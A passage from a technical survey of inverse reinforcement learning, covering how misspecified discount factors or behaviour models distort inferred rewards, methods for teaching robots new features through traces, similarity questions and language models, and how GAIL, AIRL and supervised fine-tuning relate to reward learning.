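| Takes better actions exponentially more often, judging each as if all later actions will be optimal (Boltzmann model) | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Follows the causal maximum entropy model | No simple description | A wrong β |

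The Boltzmann model is therefore much safer than assuming optimality. It is robust to a wrong β, which agrees with the original three-route calculation, where a learner that did not know β could still recover the ratio of the weights. But none of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how the environment works. Skalse and Abate found the discount result surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

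Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the learned reward, contrary to what they had earlier expected. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount factor, in some cases the learned reward is about as far from the true reward as an unrelated one. The only exception is an environment in which actions have no effect on what happens next.

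The reason is potential shaping. In the row of five cells, taking away 9 points for entering cell 5 and adding 10 for leaving it changed nothing at a discount factor of 0.9. The same is true of 900 and 1,000 points, so a reward that includes them fits the expert's behaviour equally well. But if the correct discount factor is 0.91, that reward gives a net 10 points for each visit to cell 5, even though the expert has no interest in that cell. With larger cancelling amounts, the same small error in the discount factor would produce a larger false reward.

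Errors about the environment work in a similar way. A reward might give 1,000 points for one outcome of an action and −1,000 for another. If the learner's model assigns the outcomes equal probability, it gives the action an average reward of zero, but if the first outcome's true probability is 51%, the average is 20 points.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, if the learner considers all possible rewards. This is because two experts with very slight and exactly opposite preferences both act almost at random, so a tiny error can make the learner mistake one for the other and rank every policy backwards. The mistake would matter little if the expert were nearly indifferent, but it could be serious if the expert cared a great deal and chose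 carelessly, and both kinds of expert behave the same way.

Reliable experts cause a different difficulty, because the evidence about their weights comes from rare choices. In the original example, the expert takes route A on 0.247% of trips and route C on 0.033%. Suppose that, because of some habit, the expert takes C on 0.3% of trips instead, with the extra trips coming from B. Repeating the earlier calculation gives

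−2w₁ = ln(0.247/0.3) = −0.19, so w₁ ≈ +0.10.

A change in fewer than three trips per thousand has turned the robot's dislike of long routes into a slight preference for them. The laptop weight moves from −4 to −2.9, so the robot would still avoid laptops, but it would prefer the longer of two corridors if neither had a laptop nearby.

A learner can also be wrong about which options the expert had. If someone had locked the door to route A and the robot had no record of it, the expert's trips by route B would look like a preference. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies such errors, and Skalse and Abate report that they can be catastrophic.

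### Assumptions that limit the damage

These results describe worst cases, in which a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Experiments give some idea of what happens in more ordinary cases. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that have a correct model of the expert's irrationality with learners that always use the Boltzmann model. In random environments and a driving simulation, using the wrong model did much more harm than the irrationality itself. Some kinds of irrationality even made the reward easier to infer when the learner modeled them correctly.

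One example is a person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good. A missing feature, such as a hazard on the way to the better reward, could also explain the walk.

More accurate behaviour models should therefore help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts to build them, including models of people who avoid risk or who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Other researchers have tried to learn the behaviour model from data, separately from the reward, but ran into significant practical difficulties. No realistic model of human behaviour will be perfect, so the learner must also tolerate some error.

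Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small, carefully chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also show that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human behaviour. They checked their results in simulations and with human data.

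Skalse and Abate object to two of these assumptions. The first is that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true unless something else narrows down the possible rewards. The second is strong log-concavity, which they consider opaque and largely unexamined. It roughly requires the fit to get worse at some minimum rate as the weights move away from the best ones.

The three routes suggest how much that rate matters. In the maximum entropy model, the fit worsens faster when the features vary more from trip to trip. The expert takes route B on 99.7% of trips, so the features hardly vary. In the least certain direction, a small error in the expert's average features can cause an error about 1,500 times as large in the weights. The error in the weights is still proportional to the error in the features, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful here.

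Another option is to restrict the set of possible rewards. The examples of cell 5 and the two outcomes depend on large rewards that cancel, which a short list of features may be unable to represent. Skalse and Abate agree that suitable restrictions could avoid some of their negative results. For instance, if the expert is known to be rewarded for only one particular kind of step, the learner can find the best policies even with the wrong discount factor. But they warn that the restricted set must contain the true reward, and it does not when the learner is missing a feature.

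## Asking people and language models which features matter

A short list of features helps only if it includes the ones the expert cares about, so the learner needs a way to find any that are missing. Demonstrations are a poor source because each one reflects all of the expert's preferences at once. But people can give input about a single feature, and language models can suggest features from general knowledge. The greedy teaching method of Haug and colleagues also added features, but its expert had to know the true weights and everything the learner measured.

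### Guiding the robot along a feature

In feature expansive reward learning (FERL), a person teaches a feature by moving the robot. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and guides it outwards until the distance feels comfortable (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*). This movement is a feature trace, a sequence of states along which the feature starts high and keeps falling. Giving the feature's value in every state would take the person far more effort, and people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences.

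The method has four steps:

1. The person gives several traces, preferably from different directions and heights.
2. The learner splits each trace into pairs of states. In every pair, the earlier state should have the higher value. A trace of 31 states, the average in one experiment, gives 465 pairs.
3. A neural network φ learns the feature from these pairs.
4. The learner adds φ to its list and fits reward weights to all the features, using demonstrations or corrections.

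In the third step, the network's probability that state s has a higher value than state s′ is

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))),

and training minimises

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)].

The first sum runs over the ordered pairs. The second runs over pairs of starting states and pairs of final states from different traces, and it favours equal values within each pair. Without the second sum, the feature might fall from 10 to 8 along one trace and from 3 to 1 along another, even though both began above the laptop. A person who wants to start a trace where the feature is only half as strong can give a percentage.

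A trace gives the order of the values but not their spacing. A feature that falls steadily with distance and one that falls steeply at first both put the states in the right order, but they lead to different rewards. A trace also doesn't show whether the person likes or dislikes the feature, so the learner has to find that out in the fourth step.

A robot that is already working can ask for traces when it needs them. If someone pushes its arm and the inferred β is low, the robot learns a new feature, starts its weight at zero, and then uses the same push to adjust the weights.

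Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues taught six features to a real robot arm. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and closeness to a laptop. A feature for passing between two objects needed more, and even then the robot learned only its general shape. When the network received all 97 measurements of the arm and objects, it often relied on spurious correlations, so the researchers cut the list to 36 and trained on positions or orientations alone. Teaching a feature this way therefore requires knowing what the feature depends on, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

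### Traces compared with deep IRL

One experiment tested whether traces were worth the effort by comparing FERL with a deep network trained by maximum entropy IRL on demonstrations alone. The robot started with no features, and the people providing the data knew both methods well.

| Features in the true reward | Data for FERL | Data for deep IRL | Better behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations | About equal |
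| Table and laptop | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | FERL |
| Table, laptop and personal space | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | FERL |

Demonstrations were about twice as long as traces, so deep IRL had more data in total. In another test, the robot lacked only one feature, and the deep network received the known features as inputs. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data and improved with more traces. The deep network's reward did not steadily improve over its ten demonstrations.

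Part of the advantage is that traces cover places that good demonstrations avoid. For example, to teach the feature "closeness to a laptop", a person starts the trace right above the laptop.

Twelve novices then taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic prevented them from using the real arm. They dragged the simulated arm with a mouse and gave ten traces per feature. The errors in their features were much closer to those of the researchers' features than to those of an untrained network. When only one feature was missing, the novices' features still led to better rewards than deep IRL did. When all the features came from novices, FERL had no significant advantage, presumably because the errors in several features added up. However, deep IRL had the benefit of expert demonstrations from the physical robot.

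### Asking which behaviours are alike

Some features people care about are hard to demonstrate. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues give the example of comfort, which a person may value without knowing how to trace it. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) give people the easier task of picking the two most similar trajectories out of three. If people judge similarity by the features that matter to them, their answers can be used to learn a feature space before anyone has chosen a task or a reward.

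A network maps each trajectory τ to a list of features φ(τ), and d is the squared distance between two such lists. If the person pairs P with Q and leaves out N, the loss is

L = max(0, d(P,Q) − d(P,N) + m) + max(0, d(Q,P) − d(Q,N) + m).

The loss is zero when P and Q are closer to each other than either is to N, by at least the margin m.

With metres and seconds near the laptop as the current features, the three routes past the laptop are A at (4, 2), B at (6, 0) and C at (6, 2). A person who cares mostly about the laptop says that A and C are alike. But C has a squared distance of 4 to both A and B, so the loss is 1 if m = 1. Doubling the scale of the seconds raises the squared distance from C to B to 16 and leaves the distance from C to A unchanged, which brings the loss to zero. The learner can infer from the person's answer that laptop time matters more than it assumed, but not whether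 the person wants more or less of it.

The loss depends only on distances, so rotating the feature space does not change the loss, and the learned features may again be mixtures of the true ones.

In simulation, Bobu, Liu and colleagues varied the number of questions from 100 to 1,000. For an arm with four relevant features, 100 questions were too few to help. With more questions, the learned features predicted the true ones better than features trained to reconstruct trajectories or to predict preferences. An untrained network often did better than the features trained on preferences, which the researchers attribute to spurious features in the preference data.

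They also asked ten people 100 similarity questions each and pooled the answers. The resulting features predicted the two true features twice as well as an untrained network's did. These features also improved predictions of each person's preferences, and worked about as well for a person whose similarity answers had been left out, so other people could answer many of the questions on a user's behalf.

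The effect was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found the flat view of the arm misleading. Others struggled to choose between a pair that matched on height and a pair that matched on distance to the laptop. That choice depends on how much each feature matters, so similarity answers partly reflect preferences.

### Marking what an instruction makes relevant

A sentence such as "Stay away from the laptop" identifies a feature with much less effort than a trace or a hundred questions. The November 2025 paper *Masked IRL* uses a language model to turn such sentences into constraints on the reward, in three steps:

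1. If the instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. It then writes a more specific instruction. If the demonstration swings around the laptop, the result might be "Stay away from the laptop". If several readings fit, it returns them all.
2. The language model marks each of the d entries in the robot's state as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0). For the laptop instruction, the positions of the gripper and the laptop are relevant.
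3. A neural network learns a reward r(s | ℓ) that depends on both the state s and the instruction ℓ.

Training minimises the usual maximum entropy loss plus λ times a masking loss,

L_mask = E[Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|],

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise between 0 and 1 added to entry j. The loss penalises the reward for changing when an irrelevant entry changes. Relevant entries add nothing to it.

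A simpler option is to set the irrelevant entries to zero, but if the mask is wrong, the learner can't recover the lost information. The softer penalty is safer because a masked entry can keep its weight if the demonstrations support it strongly enough. With a linear reward, adding noise ε to entry j changes the reward by wⱼε. Since ε averages 1/2, the penalty per state is |wⱼ|/2 for each masked entry.

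In the earlier example, the robot could explain the three routes with weights of −4 per second near the laptop and 0 per turn, or 0 and +4, or −2 and +2. If the mask marks turns as irrelevant, the penalty selects −4 and 0, which are the expert's weights. If it wrongly marks seconds near the laptop as irrelevant instead, the penalty selects 0 and +4, and the demonstrations provide no evidence against these weights.

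With demonstrations added from the building where the clear route has fewer turns, the data support a weight of −4 on the seconds and 0 on turns. If λ is small, the wrong mask only shrinks the −4 somewhat. Deleting the seconds would leave only turns to explain the demonstrations, and turns would need a weight of +4 in one building and −4 in the other. Soft masking can therefore tolerate a wrong mask, but only where the demonstrations contradict it.

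In simulation, a robot arm handed over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Each of five features could be good, bad or irrelevant, which gave 242 possible preferences. The learner trained on 40 preferences, then adapted to 30 new ones, and was scored on how often its learned reward picked the better of two trajectories. Deletion needed up to 33% more demonstrations than soft masking to do as well, and the same network without masks needed 4.7 times as many as soft masking. Deletion also beat the network without masks when the masks were perfect, but it did poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

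The next table shows how accurate the language model's masks were. Precision is the share of marked entries that were relevant, recall is the share of relevant entries that the model marked, and F1 combines the two.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

With clear instructions, the model marked every relevant entry but also marked some irrelevant ones. This error is safer than missing a relevant entry, because the learner treats a wrongly marked entry as it would have without a mask. Clarification reduced the number of irrelevant entries marked but not the number of relevant entries missed.

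The clarified instructions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time on average over five rounds. The reward models then trained on the most accurate of those rounds, which can only be identified by someone who already knows what the person meant. On new preferences, soft masking with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher success rate than the network without masks trained on ambiguous instructions.

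The reward models also transferred to a real robot arm. On 1,200 demonstrations by two experienced people, masking the reward reduced the gap between the trajectories it chose and the best ones by 44.8%. Perfect masks reduced the gap by 59.4%.

### Proposing features by contrast

A mask selects from the measurements the robot already has, and the network still has to build a feature such as distance out of them. A language model can also propose the feature itself. Sapora and colleagues had a language model write whole reward programs, whereas Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use one only for the features and leave the weights to IRL. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

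1. The learner finds the best trajectory under its current reward.
2. The language model compares that trajectory with the demonstration and names one feature that could explain the difference.
3. The language model writes code to compute the feature.
4. Maximum entropy IRL fits weights to the enlarged list. The loop ends when the learner's best trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

The comparison directs the language model to what the current features do not explain. The table shows scores for trajectories to new goals, from 0 for the worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best.

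| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model lists all features at once | Language model also sets the weights | Reward learned from the raw state | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove (grid world) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Laptop (robot arm) | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Cup orientation (robot arm) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Height above the table (robot arm) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
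| Distance to a person (robot arm) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Learning from the raw state was no better than choosing at random. The language model alone did better but tended to list many irrelevant features. On a real legged robot with an arm, it included the distance to every object in the room.

Two details make these results look better than a real user could expect. The loop's stopping rule compared trajectories on the true features, which a real learner does not have. The prompt for the robot arm also included a note that the cup was fragile and might slip, which hints at keeping it low and upright.

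A feature list that only grows can become cluttered. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) presents FLEX, which can broaden or remove features as well as add them. Suppose a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX adds distance to the laptop, broadens it to distance from electronic devices, and drops an old feature about a bowl. It then learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

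On seven grid-world problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. ALGAE scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once produced scores between 0.64 and 0.99. In 105 separate trials of each operation, the language model made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding a feature, 5.7% when broadening one and 3.8% when removing one.

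Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended effects, but not on ease of use.

FLEX uses language only to decide which features matter, so the instruction "Stay even further away from the laptop" has no effect on the weights, even though it is a natural thing to say to a robot that already avoids the laptop.

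### How much people must do and know

These methods require different kinds of effort. A feature trace takes a physical movement but gives hundreds of comparisons. People may have to answer hundreds of similarity questions, but many users can share the result. A sentence takes seconds to give, and people may not have to give one every time. Hwang and colleagues, who attach reasons to preferences, tested their method on pairs of cubes whose colours they had swapped after training. In one task, the learned reward ranked 82% of pairs correctly when every training comparison came with a reason, 78% when only a quarter did, and 54% when none did. But a program wrote these reasons, and people's reasons may be vaguer or wrong.

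Answering a question can also be easier than giving another demonstration. When features vary widely, *Robots That Know What to Ask* requests new demonstrations from someone who has already struggled with the task. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better.

Their learner keeps what it inferred about the features that the person demonstrated carefully and discards what it inferred about the neglected ones. It then shows the person the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most, and explains which features to focus on. In simulation, correcting the learner's starting beliefs this way improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% with few questions. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and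 combining them worked better than using either alone.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether people can work out for themselves what they value. In the study of feature traces, the researchers told participants which features to teach. In the study of similarity questions, the researchers described both features beforehand, and they concede that they "almost 'engineered'" how participants thought about the task. The participants who tested FLEX saw a trajectory that followed a preset preference and corrected the robot to match it. All three studies therefore show that people can convey a feature once they have it in mind. A surgeon who acts on a cue without being aware of it would have nothing to trace or name, though similarity questions might still reveal the cue.

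### When the language model guesses wrong

Laptops and turns explain the expert's choices equally well on the original three routes. A language model would almost certainly choose laptops, because people carrying drinks usually worry about electronics and rarely about turns. That is right for this expert, but the language model would give the same answer for an expert who liked turning, and no demonstration on those routes would correct it.

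Demonstrations can convey some unusual preferences. Bobu, Liu and colleagues describe a person who wants a small espresso kept close to the laptop, to leave the rest of the table clear. The language model only needs to mark the laptop as relevant, because the demonstrations then determine whether the robot should approach or avoid it. The risk of error is greater when the language model never considers the relevant feature. Peng and colleagues say that their method works only where the language model's assumptions agree with the desired behaviour. The FLEX paper likewise says that common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences.

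Broadening a feature can also hide a personal preference. Suppose someone wants the robot to avoid a borrowed laptop but doesn't mind it moving near their own old phone. If FLEX replaces distance to the laptop with distance to electronics, both objects share one weight, and the robot can't learn to treat them differently however many demonstrations the person gives.

Removing features has a similar risk. In the FLEX example, the user's remark about the laptop does not mention the bowl, so the language model is inferring that it should remove the bowl feature. In the experiment with the coffee-carrying arm, an early request to go near the bowl was a mistake, and forgetting that request helped. A user who had meant the request might lose a preference without noticing.

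Merker and colleagues use a language model to judge which features are irrelevant, and start the weights on those features near zero. When the robot explains what to focus on, the learner assumes that the person ignored everything else. The person's answers therefore cannot restore a feature that the language model wrongly dismissed.

*Masked IRL*, ALGAE and FLEX all used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to choose the relevant entries or features. Newer models would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, such as marking the wrong object. But where this person differs can't be inferred from what people usually want, so someone has to check the result. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues suggest two checks for features learned from traces, which would also suit proposed features. The learner could use β to test whether the new list explains the person's behaviour. It could also display the feature,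 or some behaviour that results from it, and let the person accept or reject it. A feature like turning would pass the first check because it fits every choice on the three routes. The second check depends on the person noticing the problem in the examples the robot displays.

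## Copying behaviour and learning the goal

The robot that counts turns makes the same choices as the expert on the three routes, even though its reward is wrong. Whether this matters depends on what the robot has to do next. A learner can predict the expert's actions, get the same results as the expert, act as the expert would somewhere new, or rank outcomes as the expert does. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next.

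| Achievement | Test | A learner that passes this test but fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the expert's actions in familiar situations | Compare predictions with demonstrations held back from training | A driving policy that predicts the expert well but crashes when it drives |
| Matching the expert's results in the same environment | Let the learner act there | A policy that walks well until two of the robot's legs stop working |
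| Acting as the expert would in a changed environment | Change the environment, train a policy on the learned reward, and compare it with the expert | A model of firms that predicts their investment but not how much they value a productive year |
| Ranking outcomes as the expert does | Ask the expert to compare outcomes, including ones the expert cannot influence | – |

### Two routes and no laptop

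Suppose the robot now works at a table with no laptop, where it can take a route of either 4 or 8 metres. The expert loses one point per metre, so the short route scores 4 points higher and the expert takes it on 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%, of trips. The robot that measured only length learned a false reward of +2.65 per metre, so it almost always takes the long route. Under the true reward, it averages −8.0 points per trip, compared with the expert's −4.1.

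The robot that counts metres and turns has a reward of −1 per metre and +4 per turn. If the two new routes have the same number of turns, it behaves exactly like the expert. If the long route has two more turns than the short one, it takes the long route on 98% of trips. Success in one new environment is therefore weak evidence that a learner has the right reward, unless that environment separates the features the learner might have confused.

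A robot that had only learned to take route B would have no basis for choosing between the new routes.

### How a clone's errors compound

Behavioural cloning treats each recorded action as the correct answer for its state. It trains the policy π that maximises

E[log π(a|s)]

over the demonstrations. The learner needs neither a model of the environment nor any practice in it.

The actions of a policy cloned from demonstrations determine which states it reaches. After a small steering error, a car may be closer to the kerb than the expert ever was. The demonstrations do not show how to get back, so another error becomes more likely.

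Suppose the clone makes its first mistake with probability ε at each step, never recovers, and loses one point on every step from then on. Over T steps, as long as εT is small, the expected loss is about

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001, the loss is about 0.055 points over 10 steps and 5 points over 100 steps, so making the task ten times as long multiplies the loss by about 90. A clone that recovered immediately from each mistake would lose 0.01 points over 10 steps and 0.1 points over 100.

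Older theory gives the same quadratic growth as a worst case. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, also describe a newer result in which the guarantee does not get worse for longer tasks. Both results can hold partly because longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from, which can lower ε. But the newer result requires training to find the exact minimum of the loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance.

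### Matching the expert without a usable reward

Adversarial imitation avoids compounding errors by letting the learner act in the environment during training. A policy's occupancy measure, ρ(s,a), is its discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. For any reward r(s,a), the policy's value is the sum of ρ(s,a)r(s,a) over all pairs. A learner whose occupancy measure equals the expert's therefore achieves the same value as the expert under every such reward, including rewards that depend on features nobody has listed. This requires only that the learner can distinguish the relevant states.

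Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that when maximum entropy IRL places no restrictions on the reward function, the best policy for the inferred reward has exactly the same occupancy measure as the expert's policy. They therefore search for that policy directly, without inferring a reward.

Exact matching is impractical with a limited number of demonstrations, because the learner would have to avoid every state that happens not to appear in them. Their method, GAIL, uses a classifier to judge how similar the two occupancy measures are. The classifier estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert. The two take turns to improve. With unlimited data, the best classifier is

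D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_L(s,a)),

where ρ_E belongs to the expert and ρ_L to the learner.

In the original room, a robot that starts by taking each route a third of the time gets a score of 0.75 for route B, 0.007 for A and 0.001 for C, so it learns to take B more often. It does not need to measure the time near the laptop, as long as it can tell the routes apart. Once its frequencies match the expert's, all three scores are 0.5. The finished classifier therefore gives a constant reward, and a new robot trained on it would have no reason to prefer any route. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) makes this point about GAIL in general, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not classify GAIL fully as IRL because GAIL does not recover a reward.

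GAIL copies expert behaviour well, as it was designed to. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 steps each. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid robot, GAIL matched the expert at every number of demonstrations they tried, while cloning never got past 60% of the way from random to expert performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with an arm.

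Ho and Ermon also tested two methods that match the expert on a fixed list of features. These did well on the simplest tasks, but on a four-legged robot called the ant they did worse than random actions. Ho and Ermon explain that such methods can only use rewards built from the listed features, so they fail when no such reward explains the expert's behaviour well. The robot that measured only length had the same problem.

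### Separating the reward from the environment

Fu and colleagues changed the classifier so that it leaves a reward behind. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds the learner's own action probabilities into it, with the same formula that GRACE uses to score its programs:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

The classifier still ends up at 0.5 everywhere, but now this requires exp(f(s,a)) to equal the expert's action probability, so the learned function f is the logarithm of the expert's policy. This is one of the many rewards that explain the expert's behaviour. It rewards the actions themselves, as if a commuter walked to the station because they liked walking, so it still rewards the old actions in a new environment.

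Other shaped rewards can fail too, such as the one that adds 10 points for every move out of cell 5 and subtracts 9 for every move into it. Suppose the learner has stored the 9-point loss as a penalty for moving right from cell 4. If someone then installs a passage from cell 3 straight to cell 5, the learner can collect the 10 points without losing the 9.

To prevent this, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward that depends only on the state and a separate shaping term:

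f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network h can absorb the shaping, and the learner keeps only g for use elsewhere. If the true reward, like g, depends only on the state, and the environment links all its states, then g provably equals the true reward up to a constant. Two states are linked if the expert can reach both in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

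In the row where an expert at either end has to turn back, cell 1 is linked to 3 and 3 to 5, but no link connects odd cells to even ones, so the condition fails and a bonus for odd cells would go undetected. In the row with walls, an expert in cell 1 can stay or move to cell 2, which links the two groups.

This condition is sufficient when actions have predictable results, but not in general. The proof assumes that all the states an action might lead to must have the same potential, but when outcomes are random, only the average potentials have to agree. For example, if the next state is random whatever the expert does, every state is linked to every other, but we can't learn anything from the expert's behaviour about which states are good. The rank test for identifying a state-only reward does not have this problem, because it checks whether actions change the probabilities of the next states.

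In one transfer test, Fu and colleagues trained the ant to run, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The table shows the average scores, which can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Normal ant | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, keeping its policy | 1,359 | −59 |
| AIRL, with a state-only reward | 1,089 | 130 |
| Training on the true reward | 1,538 | 316 |

With the learned reward, the damaged ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a movement that appeared in no demonstration. GAIL's policy did not move the ant forward at all. But the ant trained on the learned reward scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward. Restricting the reward to states also lowered performance when nothing had changed, cutting the score of HalfCheetah, another running robot, from 1,840 to 892. A state-only reward cannot represent a preference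 about actions, such as using less effort.

A second test used a maze with a wall that moved from one side to the other. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently, while the other methods headed for the old, blocked path. In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour after the dynamics changed, but a reward on states and actions led to behaviour barely better than random.

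### When a reward is sure to transfer

A learner can act correctly in a new environment without knowing the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues consider a learner that has watched two experts with the same reward. They show that every reward that fits both experts leads to the best policy in a third environment if and only if watching a third expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. This condition holds when adding the third environment raises the rank of their matrix by exactly n, the number of states, and fails otherwise.

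The behaviour of two experts with different discount factors in the turning row does not determine the bonus for odd cells. This does not matter in the same row with any third discount factor, because the bonus would not affect behaviour there either. It does matter in the walled row, where a robot that wrongly believed in a large enough bonus could stand in cell 1 and walk into the wall forever.

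A learned reward can predict behaviour in a new environment even when the demonstrations do not identify the true reward. Observing two investing firms, whose productivity had volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, did not identify the reward, because the firms cannot influence their productivity. The condition for transfer still held for a third firm with a volatility of 0.6, and the learned reward predicted that firm's behaviour. On the windy grid, a reward learned from four experts was visibly different from the true reward but gave the optimal policy under a new pattern of winds.

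The requirement is stricter if the reward has to work under arbitrary new dynamics. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that the reward must then be known up to a constant.

All these conditions assume that the learner knows the experts' exact policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the same two researchers, shows what can happen when the learner has only demonstrations. Its example has a good state, a bad state and two environments. Actions have no effect in the first environment, and one action has a tiny effect in the second. The rank condition holds no matter how tiny the effect is, so exact policies would reveal the reward. But with a slight error in the estimated policy, the learner could conclude that the bad state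 is the good one. In a third environment, where actions do have an effect, the expert would leave the good state 34% of the time, compared with 64% for a learner with the reversed reward.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms, and the angle θ measures how differently the two sets are oriented. If both experts are within a small distance δ of optimal under the learned reward, then the loss in any new environment is at most

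δ / (c sin²(θ/2)),

where c depends on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. The constants are also enormous. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and the usual entropy term at full weight, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The formula is more useful as advice to choose experts in very different environments than as an estimate of the loss.

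Their experiments support that advice. Two experts crossed a grid, one with wind from the north and the other with wind from the east, and the learner received between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each. As the winds got stronger, the angle grew and the learned reward transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one with rearranged controls.

A reward learned from only one expert provably transfers, approximately, to environments close enough to the original. This gives some assurance that a robot can reuse its learned reward in a similar room, but only if its features can represent the true reward.

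### Fine-tuning on expert text

Companies that build language models usually train them first on huge amounts of text and then on examples of good answers, a second stage called supervised fine-tuning. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing text as a decision process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one), which is added to the text to form the new state. Everything about this environment is known except the reward.

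Fine-tuning maximises the probability of the expert's next token, which makes it behavioural cloning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it is also a form of IRL. They compare it with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), which searches for the values Q of actions instead of searching for the reward. Let Q(s,a) be the network's raw score for token a after text s, and let V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), so that log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Without discounting, the implied reward for a token is Q(s,a) − V(s′), and IQ-Learn maximises

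J(Q) = E[Σₜ (Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁))] − E[V(s₀)].

Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) in each term gives

J(Q) = E[Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + V(s₀) − V(s_end)] − E[V(s₀)].

The two V(s₀) terms cancel. If a finished text has value zero, only the log-probabilities remain, and maximising them is supervised fine-tuning. The proof needs the discount factor to be 1, each token to have a predictable effect, and IQ-Learn to place no extra penalty on the reward.

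To use the result, Li and colleagues take a reward for each token from the trained model. The log-probability itself is a shaped version of the implied reward, but it is never positive, so a model trained to maximise its total learns to stop early. Ten tokens with a probability of one half each add up to −6.9, and twenty add up to −13.9. They therefore subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

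r(s,a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

A token gets a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. Reinforcement learning then trains the model further on this reward, using the same 100,000 prompts as before.

GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the fine-tuned model, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. The table shows the range over three sets of instructions.

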